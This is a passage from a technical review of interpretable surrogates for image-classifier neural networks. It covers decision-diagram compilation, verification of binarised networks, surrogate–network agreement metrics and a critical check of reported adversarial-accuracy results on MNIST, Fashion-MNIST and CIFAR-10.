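Li, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models*, look for a probabilistic model in which the forward pass computes the exact answer. They start from the same Bayesian network and change it in two steps. First, they turn the graph into a tree by copying any neuron that feeds several others, along with everything that leads into it, so that each copy feeds only one neuron. Then they replace every hidden node with $L$ copies, again copying everything that leads into it, and divide the weights by $L$.

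The copies vary at random, but the average of many copies settles near their common probability, which is the number the neural network passes on. In the example above, drawing the copies independently gives 0.459 with one copy, 0.569 with two, 0.584 with ten and 0.616 with a hundred, and the limit is the neural network's 0.622. Li and colleagues prove that this happens at every hidden node. As $L \to \infty$,

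$$P(H = 1 \mid x) \to \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j g_j + \sum_i \theta_i\,\sigma(p_i)\Big)$$

where the $g_j$ are inputs feeding node $H$, the $\sigma(p_i)$ are the probabilities of its hidden parents, and $w_j$ and $\theta_i$ are the weights. The right-hand side is what the neuron computes. A second theorem shows that the gradients used in training also match in the limit.

The proofs assume sigmoid activations. Li and colleagues extend the result to ReLU using Schlesinger's sum-of-sigmoids argument, and they leave the formal analysis of normalisation layers to future work. They also acknowledge that the model is impossible to build. Even with $L = 10$, a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each would need over a billion nodes for each output.

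The theory suggests adjusting a trained network's probabilities by sampling its hidden values with a finite $L$ and training a little further. Li and colleagues tried this on a forest-cover dataset and measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. With $L = 10$, the error fell in three of four tests, in one case from 4.2% to 2.4%, but rose in the fourth from 4.3% to 7.7%.

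Neither theorem helps someone who wants a small, readable surrogate. An exact match would not help with robustness either, because the surrogate would make all the original network's mistakes.

### Decision diagrams

Adnan Darwiche's group at the University of California, Los Angeles, discards the probabilities and keeps only the labels. A Bayesian network classifier with two classes outputs "yes" if the probability of the positive class reaches some threshold. It therefore computes a function from feature values to yes or no, which one can represent without probabilities.

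Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, use a naive Bayes classifier for university admissions as an example. It has four yes-or-no features and admits an applicant if the probability of admission is at least 0.5. For applicants with work experience, three features remain:

| First application? | Passed exam? | Good grades? | Probability | Decision | Fewest flips to change it |
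|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.035 | reject | 1 |
| no | no | yes | 0.906 | admit | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0.122 | reject | 1 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.973 | admit | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 0.255 | reject | 1 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.989 | admit | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 0.564 | admit | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.997 | admit | 2 |

Three questions are enough to reproduce the decision column:

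1. Does the applicant have good grades? If so, admit. If not, go to question 2.
2. Is this a first application? If not, reject. If so, go to question 3.
3. Did the applicant pass the exam? If so, admit. If not, reject.

*Reasoning about Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Chan and Darwiche, 2003) defines an ordered decision diagram as a directed acyclic graph with one starting node and two end points, 1 and 0. Every other node is labelled with a variable and has one outgoing edge for each of that variable's values, and the variables appear in the same order on every path. Unlike in a decision tree, different paths can lead to the same node, which can keep the diagram small.

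The diagram gives the same decision as the classifier for every applicant, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's probability was 0.564 or 0.997.

### Reading robustness from a diagram

The last column of the table shows how many features have to change before the decision does. Software can compute this number from the diagram without listing all the inputs. For a given input $x$, following an edge costs 0 if it agrees with $x$ and 1 if it doesn't. The end point with the opposite label gets distance 0 and the other end point gets infinity. Working backwards from the end points, the distance at node $v$ is

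$$d(v) = \min_a \big(\,\text{cost of edge } a + d(\text{node that edge } a \text{ leads to})\,\big)$$

For the applicant in the bottom row, the target is "reject". At question 3, the "no" edge adds 1 and leads to "reject", so the distance is 1. At question 2, the "no" edge adds 1 and leads directly to "reject", while the "yes" edge adds 0 and leads to question 3, so the distance is again 1. At question 1, only the "no" edge can reach "reject". It adds 1 and leads to question 2, so the distance is 2. The calculation visits each node once, so it is fast even for a diagram with a million nodes.

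Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, calls this number the robustness of a decision and its average over all possible inputs the robustness of the model. In the example, the model robustness is $(7 \times 1 + 2)/8 = 1.125$. For classifiers in general, computing the robustness of a decision is coNP-complete and computing that of a model is #P-hard. Every known method for either problem takes exponential time in the worst case. Using a diagram moves most of this difficulty into building the diagram.

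When there are too many inputs to list, software can compute the average by constructing a second diagram for the inputs that keep their label after any single flip, then a third for those that keep it after any two flips, and so on. Counting the inputs that a diagram accepts takes time proportional to its size. In the example, all eight inputs keep their label after zero flips and one keeps it after any single flip, so the average is again $(8 + 1)/8 = 1.125$. The later diagrams can be much larger than the original.

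The same diagrams can explain decisions. Shih and colleagues look for the smallest set of features that guarantees a decision whatever values the other features take. Work experience and good grades form such a set, since the classifier admits everyone who has both. In *Formal Verification of Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018), the group used diagrams to check the behaviour of classifiers for medical diagnosis and educational assessment.

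### How large the diagrams get

Converting a classifier into a diagram is called compilation. Chan and Darwiche's method compiles a naive Bayes classifier by adding one feature at a time. The features added so far affect the decision only through the current odds of the positive class. The method therefore merges two nodes if they have the same features left to add and their odds lead to the same decision for every combination of values of those features.

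With $n$ features of at most $b$ values each, the number of nodes grows no faster than $b^{n/2}$, while a full table has $b^n$ rows. For 20 yes-or-no features, that means on the order of a thousand nodes instead of about a million rows. For 100 such features, the bound is about $10^{15}$, although real diagrams can be much smaller. Shih and colleagues extend the method to tree-shaped Bayesian networks with the class at the root and the features at the leaves, but the bound weakens to $b^{3n/4}$. They also prove that compilation is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, so a much better guarantee is unlikely.

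Diagrams can be smaller if they only approximate the classifier. *Polynomial Threshold Functions of Bounded Tree-Width* (2025) shows that diagrams of polynomial size can approximate Bayesian network classifiers whose graphs have bounded tree-width (roughly, graphs that are close to trees). Such a diagram can label some inputs differently from the classifier, so a flip count computed from it may be wrong for the classifier.

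Compiling a Liverpool surrogate would be easy by comparison, because its class node is already a table that maps intervals to labels. The resulting diagram, with one end point per label, would show how many features have to move to another interval before the label changes, but not how many pixels have to change, because its inputs are the features.

### Compiling a neural network

To reason about pixels, one has to compile the neural network itself. This is feasible for some binarised neural networks, in which every activation takes one of two values and the weights are usually 1 or −1. (Papers often shorten the name to "BNN", which is also the usual abbreviation for Bayesian neural networks, an unrelated idea.) With two-valued inputs $x_i$, a neuron outputs 1 exactly when

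$$\sum_i w_i x_i + b \geq 0$$

Suppose the weights are 1, −1 and 1 and the bias is −1. The neuron outputs 1 when $x_1 - x_2 + x_3 \geq 1$, which happens when at least two of the statements $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ and $x_3 = 1$ are true. A diagram for this neuron only has to track how many statements have been true so far. With $n$ inputs and weights of 1 or −1, it needs at most $n(n+1)/2$ nodes, or about 308,000 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. If the weights can be any real numbers, the diagram may have to distinguish far more partial sums. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) aims to build smaller diagrams for single neurons of this kind.

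Combining the neurons is harder because a second-layer neuron depends on many first-layer neurons, and a diagram in terms of pixels has to track all their partial counts at once. The number of combinations of these counts can grow exponentially with the width of the layer. Darwiche's group therefore also uses sentential decision diagrams, which branch on statements about groups of variables and can be exponentially smaller than ordered diagrams.

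Their best-known result compares two convolutional networks trained on the same set of handwritten digits. Both networks were highly accurate, and their accuracies were similar. The inputs were images of 256 black or white pixels. Darwiche reports the following figures for the compiled versions:

| | Edges in the compiled diagram | Average number of flips needed to change the label |
|---|---|---|
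| Net 1 | 3,653 | 11.77 |
| Net 2 | 440 | 3.62 |

The averages cover all $2^{256}$ possible images, so no collection of attacks could establish them. The networks' accuracies do not reveal the difference between their averages.

However, almost all of these images are random speckle that no one would recognise as a digit. A network that gives nearly all speckle the same label could have a high average even if changing one pixel would alter its label for many real digits. The flip counts of real test images are more informative in practice, and the compiled diagram can provide those too.

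Another way to keep diagrams manageable is to compile the network only for inputs near a given image. In one method, also from Darwiche's group, the software builds a candidate diagram and a logic solver searches for an input on which the diagram and the network give different outputs. The software corrects the diagram and repeats the search until the solver proves that no such input exists. *BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) instead translates blocks of the network directly into counting conditions like the one above, and then into diagrams. Both methods can count how many nearby inputs get a different label, which an attack cannot do.

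*QVIP* (2022) describes the trial-and-error approach as limited in scale and concludes that diagram methods can hardly be extended to networks that use several bits per number. An ordinary image classifier uses 16 or 32 bits per number. Rounding its weights and activations to two values usually makes it much less accurate unless it is retrained. Anyone who needs a compiled model is therefore better off training a small binarised network from the start.

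### Exact answers without a diagram

If the only question is whether any input near a given image gets a different label, a solver can answer it without a diagram, by finding such an input or proving that none exists. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks*, by Narodytska and colleagues (2018), introduced the first exact translation of a deep network into a logical formula that standard solvers can process. Most recent progress on binarised networks has used this approach.

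Kim and Luedtke (2025), in *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, write the question as an optimisation problem. Let $f_t(x')$ be the network's score for class $t$ on an altered image $x'$, and let $\bar t$ be the network's label for the unaltered image $\bar x$. The solver looks for

$$\max_{\|x' - \bar x\|_1 \le \varepsilon,\; t \neq \bar t}\; f_t(x') - f_{\bar t}(x')$$

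where the $L_1$ norm adds up the changes to all the pixels. If the maximum is zero or less, no allowed change can give another class a higher score. The pixels can have 256 shades of grey here, so the inputs need not be binary even though the neurons are.

To speed up the search, Kim and Luedtke work through the network layer by layer, identifying neurons whose output can't change within the budget, then pairs of neurons that can't take certain combinations of values. They tested this on nine MNIST networks and ten images per network, with an hour for each question. The smallest network has two hidden layers of 100 neurons and a 7.53% error rate, and the largest has four hidden layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons and a 2.32% error rate. On the largest network, the average budget they could verify rose from 0.64 with an earlier formulation to 3.88 with the full method.

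With a budget of 3.88, an attacker can turn at most three black pixels white, or shift 38 pixels by 0.1 each, while FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ can change an MNIST image by up to 78.4 in total. The verified budgets are lower bounds on robustness. On the smallest network, every method reached the same average of 7.23, and most finished all their searches in time, so that figure is probably close to the network's true limit. On the largest network, the result depended heavily on the method, and the network may well be more robust than anyone has proved.

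Solvers can have bugs, which is a serious problem if their answers are supposed to be proofs. In *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a solver that outputs proofs that a separate, formally verified program can check. In the process, they found a bug in their own solver. Their benchmark has 960 questions about binarised networks, and an adversarial input exists in 835 of them. They obtained checked proofs for 124 of the other 125, compared with 77 for the best earlier combination of solver and checker.

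Most of the questions have adversarial inputs, so counting those inputs is more informative than checking whether any exist. Yang and colleagues produced checked counts for 827 of the 960 questions, compared with 41 for an earlier method. The counts are approximate because the software adds random conditions that each remove about half of the solutions, counts the few that remain, and scales the result back up. With the experiment's settings, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. If there are 1,000 adversarial inputs, the estimate should usually fall between about 556 and 1,800. Exact counting is still much harder, and the exact counter Ganak finished only 424 of the questions.

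Some restricted questions are easy in every case. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for checking robustness against an attacker who covers part of an image with a patch of a single colour. As the colour varies, the output of a binarised network stays constant over whole ranges and changes only at certain values. For a grey patch in a fixed position, for example, each first-layer neuron's weighted sum is a linear function of the shade, so the neuron switches at most once. With 100 neurons in that layer, there are at most 101 ranges, so it is enough to test one shade from each range and the shades at the boundaries. The algorithm does not cover other attacks, such as small changes scattered over the whole image.

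For ordinary networks with real-valued activations, general verification tools are the only practical option. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which eight teams ran their tools on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. According to Yang and colleagues, such tools can handle much larger networks than the logic-based methods for binarised networks, but they don't count adversarial inputs, and tools in these competitions have repeatedly given wrong answers. Someone who wants a guarantee about a ReLU network and a particular image can run such a tool on the original network without extracting a surrogate first.

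## Measuring how closely the surrogate follows the network

Unlike a compiled diagram, which gives the same label as its classifier on every input, a Liverpool surrogate may disagree with the network it approximates, so its builder has to measure how closely it follows that network. Comparing their accuracy isn't enough, because two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

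Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Agreement is the share of inputs on which the surrogate and the network return the same label, right or wrong. If $f(x)$ is the network's label and $s(x)$ the surrogate's, then over $N$ inputs

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) = s(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network mislabels images 1 and 2 out of ten, and the surrogate mislabels images 3 and 4. Both are 80% accurate, but they agree on only six images, and the surrogate is useless for finding out why the network fails.

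One can also compare the probabilities behind the labels, usually with the KL divergence. With $p_k$ for the network's softmax probabilities and $q_k$ for the entries in the surrogate's class table, the average divergence is

$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\,\log\frac{p_k(x_i)}{q_k(x_i)}$$

Divergence can rank surrogates differently from label agreement. If the network gives three labels the probabilities 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and the surrogate gives them 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the most probable label is the same but the divergence is 0.37. If the network gives 0.51, 0.47 and 0.02 and the surrogate gives 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02, the most probable labels differ but the divergence is 0.003.

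The KL divergence also becomes infinite for every image whose row in the class table contains a zero, because softmax gives every class a nonzero probability. Filling the table by plain counting leaves many zeros, so the builder has to add pseudocounts first or use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and is always finite.

### Clean accuracy

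Alshareef measured clean accuracy on 10,000 test images per dataset, in two sets of experiments. In the first, the class node's parents are the features of the deepest chosen layer. The MNIST network has one convolutional layer, a max-pooling layer, a dense layer of 42 neurons and an output layer, with 57,336 weights and biases in total. The Fashion-MNIST network has two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling, and a dense layer of 100 neurons, with 155,094 weights and biases in total. The chosen layers are the ReLU output of the last convolution, the max-pooling layer after it, and the dense layer. The features are principal components, each divided into five intervals.

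| Features per layer | Rows in class table | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125 | 82.91% | 71.49% |
| 4 | 625 | 91.66% | 78.16% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 97.67% | 87.98% |
| Original network | – | 97.78% | 89.03% |

The best surrogates correctly label only 11 fewer MNIST images and 105 fewer Fashion-MNIST images than the networks do. Only the deepest features affect the label, so the improvement from the first row to the third comes from keeping two more principal components of the dense layer. Alshareef reports a single figure for each setting. At this level of accuracy, the sampling error on 10,000 images is about ±0.3 percentage points, so the surrogate and the network are effectively equal on MNIST.

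In the second set, all the features are parents of the class node, and the neural networks are larger. Both have four convolutional layers. The MNIST network also has two hidden dense layers of 200 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 network has one of 512 neurons. They have 312,202 and 890,410 weights and biases, respectively. The features come from the two max-pooling layers and the ReLU output of the first dense layer.

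| Features in total | Intervals | Rows in class table | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 729 | 74.78% | 39.59% |
| 6 | 4 | 4,096 | 82.55% | 49.16% |
| 9 | 3 | 19,683 | 84.45% | 51.92% |
| 9 | 4 | 262,144 | 93.08% | 63.02% |
| Original network | – | – | 99.38% | 81.04% |

Even the largest surrogate is 6.3 points behind the network on MNIST and 18 points behind on CIFAR-10. Alshareef considers this reasonable because the surrogate leaves out about twelve of the network's layers. But leaving out layers doesn't in itself reduce accuracy, because the dense layer's full activations determine the network's label. The loss must come from reducing thousands of activations to nine coarse features, or from rows with too few training images.

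The two sets of experiments can't show whether it helps to connect every feature to the class node, because they also differ in the networks, the number of features and the number of intervals. A fair comparison would change only the class node's parents.

### What the accuracies imply about agreement

Alshareef concludes from these accuracies that the surrogate is a good approximator of the network, but reports no agreement rate. The accuracies do set limits on it. Let $a$ be the network's accuracy and $b$ the surrogate's, measured on the same images. The network is wrong on a share $1-a$ and the surrogate on a share $1-b$. Even if they are never wrong on the same image, both are right on the remaining $a+b-1$, and there they must agree. In the other direction, exactly one of them is right on a share of at least $|a-b|$, and there they must disagree. So

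$$\max(0,\;a+b-1) \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1-|a-b|$$

For the best surrogate in each experiment, this gives:

| Dataset and class node's parents | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible agreement | Agreement if mistakes were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deepest features | 95.45% | 99.89% | 95.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, deepest features | 77.01% | 98.95% | 78.5% |
| MNIST, all features | 92.46% | 93.70% | 92.5% |
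| CIFAR-10, all features | 44.06% | 81.98% | 51.9% |

The last column gives the agreement expected if the two models err independently and their wrong labels are spread evenly over the nine other classes, which is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)/9$. Classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images, so even two separately trained networks usually agree more than this.

The two limits differ by twice the error rate of the more accurate model. For CIFAR-10 the difference is 38 points, so the surrogate could disagree with the network on anywhere from 18% to 56% of unaltered images. One of Alshareef's proposals for future work is a safety monitor that returns a label only when both models agree. On CIFAR-10, it would withhold a label for that same 18% to 56% of images.

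On MNIST the limits are narrow, but mostly because both models are usually right. A surrogate could agree with the first MNIST network on 95.45% of images without reproducing any of the network's 222 mistakes. It is therefore better to report agreement separately for the images the network labels correctly and those it mislabels:

$$A = a\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

For this network, the total changes by only 2.2 points between the surrogate sharing none of the network's mistakes and sharing all of them, so $A_{\text{wrong}}$ can't be judged well from the total. With 222 mistakes, the estimate of $A_{\text{wrong}}$ has a margin of up to about 7 points either way. The larger MNIST network makes only 62 mistakes, too few for a precise estimate, but the CIFAR-10 network makes about 1,900, which is plenty.

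Measuring how often the surrogate agrees with the network takes little extra work. For one small MNIST surrogate with about 81% accuracy, Alshareef gives a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often the surrogate assigns each label to each true digit. The most common confusion is between 0 and 6, with 198 images. If the network's labels replaced the true digits, the same table would show where the surrogate and the network agree and where they differ.

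### Evidence from distillation

Knowledge distillation, which trains a "student" network to reproduce the output probabilities of a usually larger "teacher" network, raises the same question. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, showed that students can be accurate without being good copies. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, a student with the same architecture as its teacher gave the same label on only about 77% of test images, with an average KL divergence of 0.84. When the teacher was a group of five networks, the best training recipe reached 86% agreement. Agreement exceeded 99% only on an easy digit task.

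These percentages don't carry over to a Liverpool surrogate. Stanton and colleagues traced much of the failure to optimisation. Training didn't find weights that matched the teacher even on the student's own training data, although the teacher's weights would have matched perfectly. A Liverpool surrogate avoids this problem because its tables are filled by counting, which doesn't require a search for weights. However, it is limited to a handful of intervals, a restriction that a student network doesn't have.

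Their method of comparison does apply to surrogates. They note that a model with 75% accuracy must agree with a 95% accurate model on at least 70% of inputs, even if the two are unrelated, while a model with 55% accuracy can agree with it on at most 60%. To separate copying from general accuracy, they also trained control students on a different teacher. These students often agreed with the first teacher almost as much as its own students did. A surrogate can be tested in a similar way by training a second network with the same architecture from a different random start. If the surrogate agrees with both networks equally often, its agreement with the first is no evidence that it has captured anything specific to that network.

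More recent studies use such controls to measure agreement on the teacher's mistakes. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models and compared students with networks trained without the teacher's outputs. Distillation often made students only slightly more similar to their teachers. Where the effect was larger, agreement rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got right. This difference may partly be a ceiling effect. If a control model already agrees with the teacher on 97% of the inputs the teacher gets right, agreement on those inputs can rise by at most 3 percentage points, but it can rise far more on the teacher's mistakes.

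Agarwal, Khare and Kumar found the same tendency in classifiers that pick out top quarks from particle collisions (*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, 2026). In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's false alarms than an identical student trained only on true labels. When two teachers disagreed about a background event, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. Distillation changed little where the teacher was most confident, because all the students already agreed with it there. A single agreement rate can hide this difference, so breaking the rate down by the network's confidence is useful.

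The builder of a surrogate meant to explain a network wants it to inherit the network's mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues treat inherited mistakes as a safety problem, which is fair if the student will replace the teacher.

Accuracy can also vary slightly while agreement stays nearly constant. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (Yaşar, 2026) tested eight combinations of teacher, student and method on CIFAR-10. Agreement was between 95.3% and 95.5% in all eight, while the change in accuracy compared with ordinary training ranged from −0.08 to +0.21 points. The KL results depended on the temperature, which divides the scores before softmax and so evens out the probabilities. Students trained to match the teacher's hidden layers were closer to the teacher in all four pairs at temperature 1, but in only two at temperature 4. Reports of KL divergence should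 therefore state the temperature.

Accuracy and agreement are even less closely linked in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between a student's performance and its agreement with the teacher. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), small models that did no better than guessing on two reasoning benchmarks still made predictions that correlated strongly with those of a much larger model. A surrogate's accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether it is useful. But when the original network is accurate, a surrogate with low accuracy cannot have high agreement with it, as the limits above show.

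### True labels or the network's labels

Alshareef's class table counts true labels, and counting the network's labels instead can change the predictions. Suppose a row contains ten training images, six of cats and four of dogs, and the network labels four of them "cat" and six "dog". Alshareef's table predicts "cat", which is right for six images but matches the network on only four. Counting the network's labels changes the prediction to "dog", which matches the network on six images and is right for four.

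For any given features and intervals, counting the network's labels maximizes the surrogate's agreement with the network on the images counted, just as counting true labels maximizes its accuracy on them. Alshareef's accuracies are therefore a reasonable test of a classifier built from the hidden features, but only an indirect test of how closely it copies the network.

If the goal is to match the network's probabilities, the builder can average its softmax outputs over the $N_c$ images in each row:

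$$q_k(c) = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{x \text{ in row } c} p_k(x)$$

This table has the smallest average KL divergence on those images of any table with the same rows. It also removes the problem of zeros, except in rows with no images.

Refitting is more useful with images the network was not trained on, because the network makes more mistakes on them. Any unlabelled images from the same source will do, and they also help fill sparse rows. Stanton and colleagues found some support for this when they trained teachers on one half of CIFAR-100. Students trained on the other half agreed with the teachers more than students trained on the teachers' half, although they were less accurate. Adding random noise or unrelated images made the students worse on every measure, so the extra images should resemble those the network will classify in use.

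### Agreement on shifted data

A surrogate's high agreement rate on ordinary test images may fall when the inputs change. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues tested this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), using simplifications much like those in the Liverpool method. They trained small language models to match nested brackets, then projected one layer's internal vectors onto a few main directions or replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster.

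Friedman and colleagues found that a simplified model with as few as four dimensions made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on bracket patterns that had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model's predictions differed considerably from it. Another simplification, which didn't depend on the data, also differed from the original, but by doing slightly better on deeper nesting. They also found gaps between simplified and original models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages.

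The main directions describe how activations vary on the data used to find them. A direction that hardly matters for familiar inputs can become important for new ones, but the projection will have discarded it. The Liverpool surrogates also depend on the training data in a second way, because it sets the interval boundaries. A builder should compare agreement on ordinary test images with agreement on unfamiliar ones, such as rotated or blurred images or digits from another collection.

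The surrogate and the network could agree closely on all of these measures and still reach their labels in different ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that a simplified model can compute the same output through different features, so the original may contain a mechanism that the copy lacks. For a Liverpool surrogate, this problem applies only to the layers it replaces.

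### Simple models on the same features

Judging how much of the 97.67% accuracy is due to the Bayesian network requires a comparison with a simpler model on the same features. In the small MNIST network, the part after the dense layer is just a logistic regression on that layer's 42 activations.

An obvious comparison is therefore logistic regression on the same five principal components, before discretisation. With ten labels, it has 60 weights and biases, while the class table has 28,125 free parameters. If logistic regression did as well or better, the accuracy would come from the network's features, and the table would need another justification, such as being easier to read. A decision tree is the other natural comparison, because it uses the labels to choose its cuts and would show whether fixed intervals waste information. Alshareef includes neither model. Both should be fitted to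 the same labels as the surrogate and compared on agreement as well as accuracy.

Another useful comparison involves no fitting at all. The builder reconstructs the dense layer's activations from the components that were kept,

$$\hat h = \mu + \sum_j \lambda_j u_j$$

undoing any rescaling of the neurons, and runs the rest of the original network on the result. Friedman and colleagues did much the same when they ran their models with projected vectors. For a surrogate whose class node depends only on the deepest features, this separates two sources of error. If the network with reconstructed activations agrees with the original on 99% of images and the surrogate on only 95%, the builder should work on the intervals, the sparse rows or the choice of labels. If both agree on 95%, the projection is probably the main problem, and keeping more components is the first thing to try.

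The builder should make these adjustments on a separate validation set and use the test images only once, at the end. Yaşar found larger gains from distillation in an earlier version of the same study, and later attributed them to choosing the settings on the test set.

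## Accuracy under attack: the reported results

A surrogate that copied the original network perfectly would be fooled by every image that fools the network. The Liverpool group reports that its surrogates are fooled less often, and treats this as an advantage. In the thesis, Alshareef claims that the surrogate outperforms the network under attack, meaning that it has a higher adversarial accuracy (the share of altered images it labels correctly). Alshareef also claims that the surrogate's accuracy falls by less when the images change from clean to attacked. These claims need separate checks, because a model can lose less accuracy than another and still be less accurate under attack.

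### How the experiments work

The attack experiments use the same networks, surrogates and 10,000 test images per dataset as the clean accuracy measurements. Each attack alters every test image using the original network's gradients. The network then classifies the altered image, and the surrogate classifies it from the network's hidden features. The surrogate keeps the projections, cuts and probability tables computed from the clean training images.

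The attacks never use the surrogate's label. For the surrogate, they are transfer attacks, computed against one model and tried on another. It is debatable whether this makes the comparison fair.

Alshareef's first experiment uses FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The second adds $L_2$ PGD and DeepFool, but its description gives no budgets. Alshareef and colleagues used budgets of 0.1 in $L_\infty$ and 10 in $L_2$ in their 2022 experiments on the same two networks, so these were probably the settings here too. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ colour values. If these run from 0 to 1, an $L_2$ budget of 10 lets PGD change every value by $10/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.18$, while FGSM can change each by 0.1.

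The thesis doesn't state PGD's step size or number of steps, or DeepFool's maximum number of iterations. These settings strongly affect how much an attack lowers accuracy.

### One attack on two small networks

In the first experiment, the class node's parents are the deepest features only, with five intervals each.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | Under FGSM | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original network | 97.78% | 60.45% | 37.33 |
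| MNIST | Surrogate, 3 features per layer | 82.91% | 56.70% | 26.21 |
| MNIST | Surrogate, 4 features per layer | 91.66% | 61.53% | 30.13 |
| MNIST | Surrogate, 5 features per layer | 97.67% | 63.83% | 33.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Original network | 89.03% | 45.13% | 43.90 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Surrogate, 3 features per layer | 71.49% | 44.34% | 27.15 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Surrogate, 4 features per layer | 78.16% | 46.65% | 31.51 |
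| Fashion-MNIST | Surrogate, 5 features per layer | 87.98% | 47.89% | 40.09 |

Under attack, the surrogates with five features per layer are more accurate than their networks by 3.38 points on MNIST and 2.76 on Fashion-MNIST. The surrogates with three features are less accurate than the networks on both datasets, although their accuracy drops the least. With 10,000 images, the sampling error on these differences is at most about 2 points, so the leads at five features are probably real for these particular networks. The leads at four features, 1.08 and 1.52 points, could be due to chance.

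These leads are small compared with the accuracy lost to the attack. The best MNIST surrogate correctly labels 338 more attacked images than the network, but it still mislabels 3,617, up from 233 before the attack. The 338 is also a net figure, so the surrogate might correct 338 of the network's mistakes and add none, or correct 2,000 and add 1,662. Alshareef doesn't report which, and the difference matters for understanding why the surrogate does better.

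### Three attacks on two larger networks

In the second experiment, all the features are parents of the class node.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD ($L_2$) | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original network | 99.38% | 92.67% | 91.87% | 89.39% |
| MNIST | Surrogate, 6 features, 3 intervals | 74.78% | 70.88% | 72.17% | 69.08% |
| MNIST | Surrogate, 6 features, 4 intervals | 82.55% | 71.86% | 77.59% | 77.86% |
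| MNIST | Surrogate, 9 features, 3 intervals | 84.45% | 76.92% | 78.96% | 79.27% |
| MNIST | Surrogate, 9 features, 4 intervals | 93.08% | 84.51% | 87.32% | 87.60% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original network | 81.04% | 22.02% | 19.80% | 22.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | Surrogate, 6 features, 3 intervals | 39.59% | 23.87% | 28.47% | 29.14% |
| CIFAR-10 | Surrogate, 6 features, 4 intervals | 49.16% | 24.55% | 30.04% | 33.26% |
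| CIFAR-10 | Surrogate, 9 features, 3 intervals | 51.92% | 27.10% | 35.46% | 38.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | Surrogate, 9 features, 4 intervals | 63.02% | 30.50% | 39.07% | 40.25% |

On MNIST, the network has higher adversarial accuracy than the surrogates in every comparison, beating the best one by 8.16 points under FGSM, 4.55 under PGD and 1.79 under DeepFool. Alshareef concludes from this experiment that even a small surrogate withstands the attacks better than the network, but this is wrong for adversarial accuracy on MNIST.

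The statement is right for CIFAR-10, where every surrogate is more accurate than the network under every attack, even the smallest surrogate, which mislabels 60% of clean images. The best surrogate leads by 8.48 points under FGSM, 19.27 under PGD and 17.30 under DeepFool, and its accuracy under PGD is almost twice the network's.

The points lost, for the networks and the best surrogates, are as follows:

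| Dataset | Model | FGSM | PGD ($L_2$) | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original network | 6.71 | 7.51 | 9.99 |
| MNIST | Best surrogate | 8.57 | 5.76 | 5.48 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original network | 59.02 | 61.24 | 58.09 |
| CIFAR-10 | Best surrogate | 32.52 | 23.95 | 22.77 |

The claim that a surrogate loses less accuracy than its network fails for the best MNIST surrogate under FGSM but holds in the other five comparisons. Two of the smaller MNIST surrogates also lose more accuracy than the network under FGSM. The two experiments together include 30 comparisons between a surrogate and its network. The surrogate loses fewer points in 27 of these but has the higher adversarial accuracy in only 16.

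Alshareef's text also gives averages over the three attacks, but they differ slightly from the table. The networks average 90.78% on MNIST and 20.00% on CIFAR-10 in the text, compared with 91.31% and 21.59% in the table. The best CIFAR-10 surrogate averages 37.28% in the text and 36.61% in the table, and the best MNIST surrogate's average loss is 6.5 points in the text and 6.6 in the table. All four of the text's figures are more favourable to the surrogate, though the differences don't change any conclusion. The table's figures are the ones to cite.

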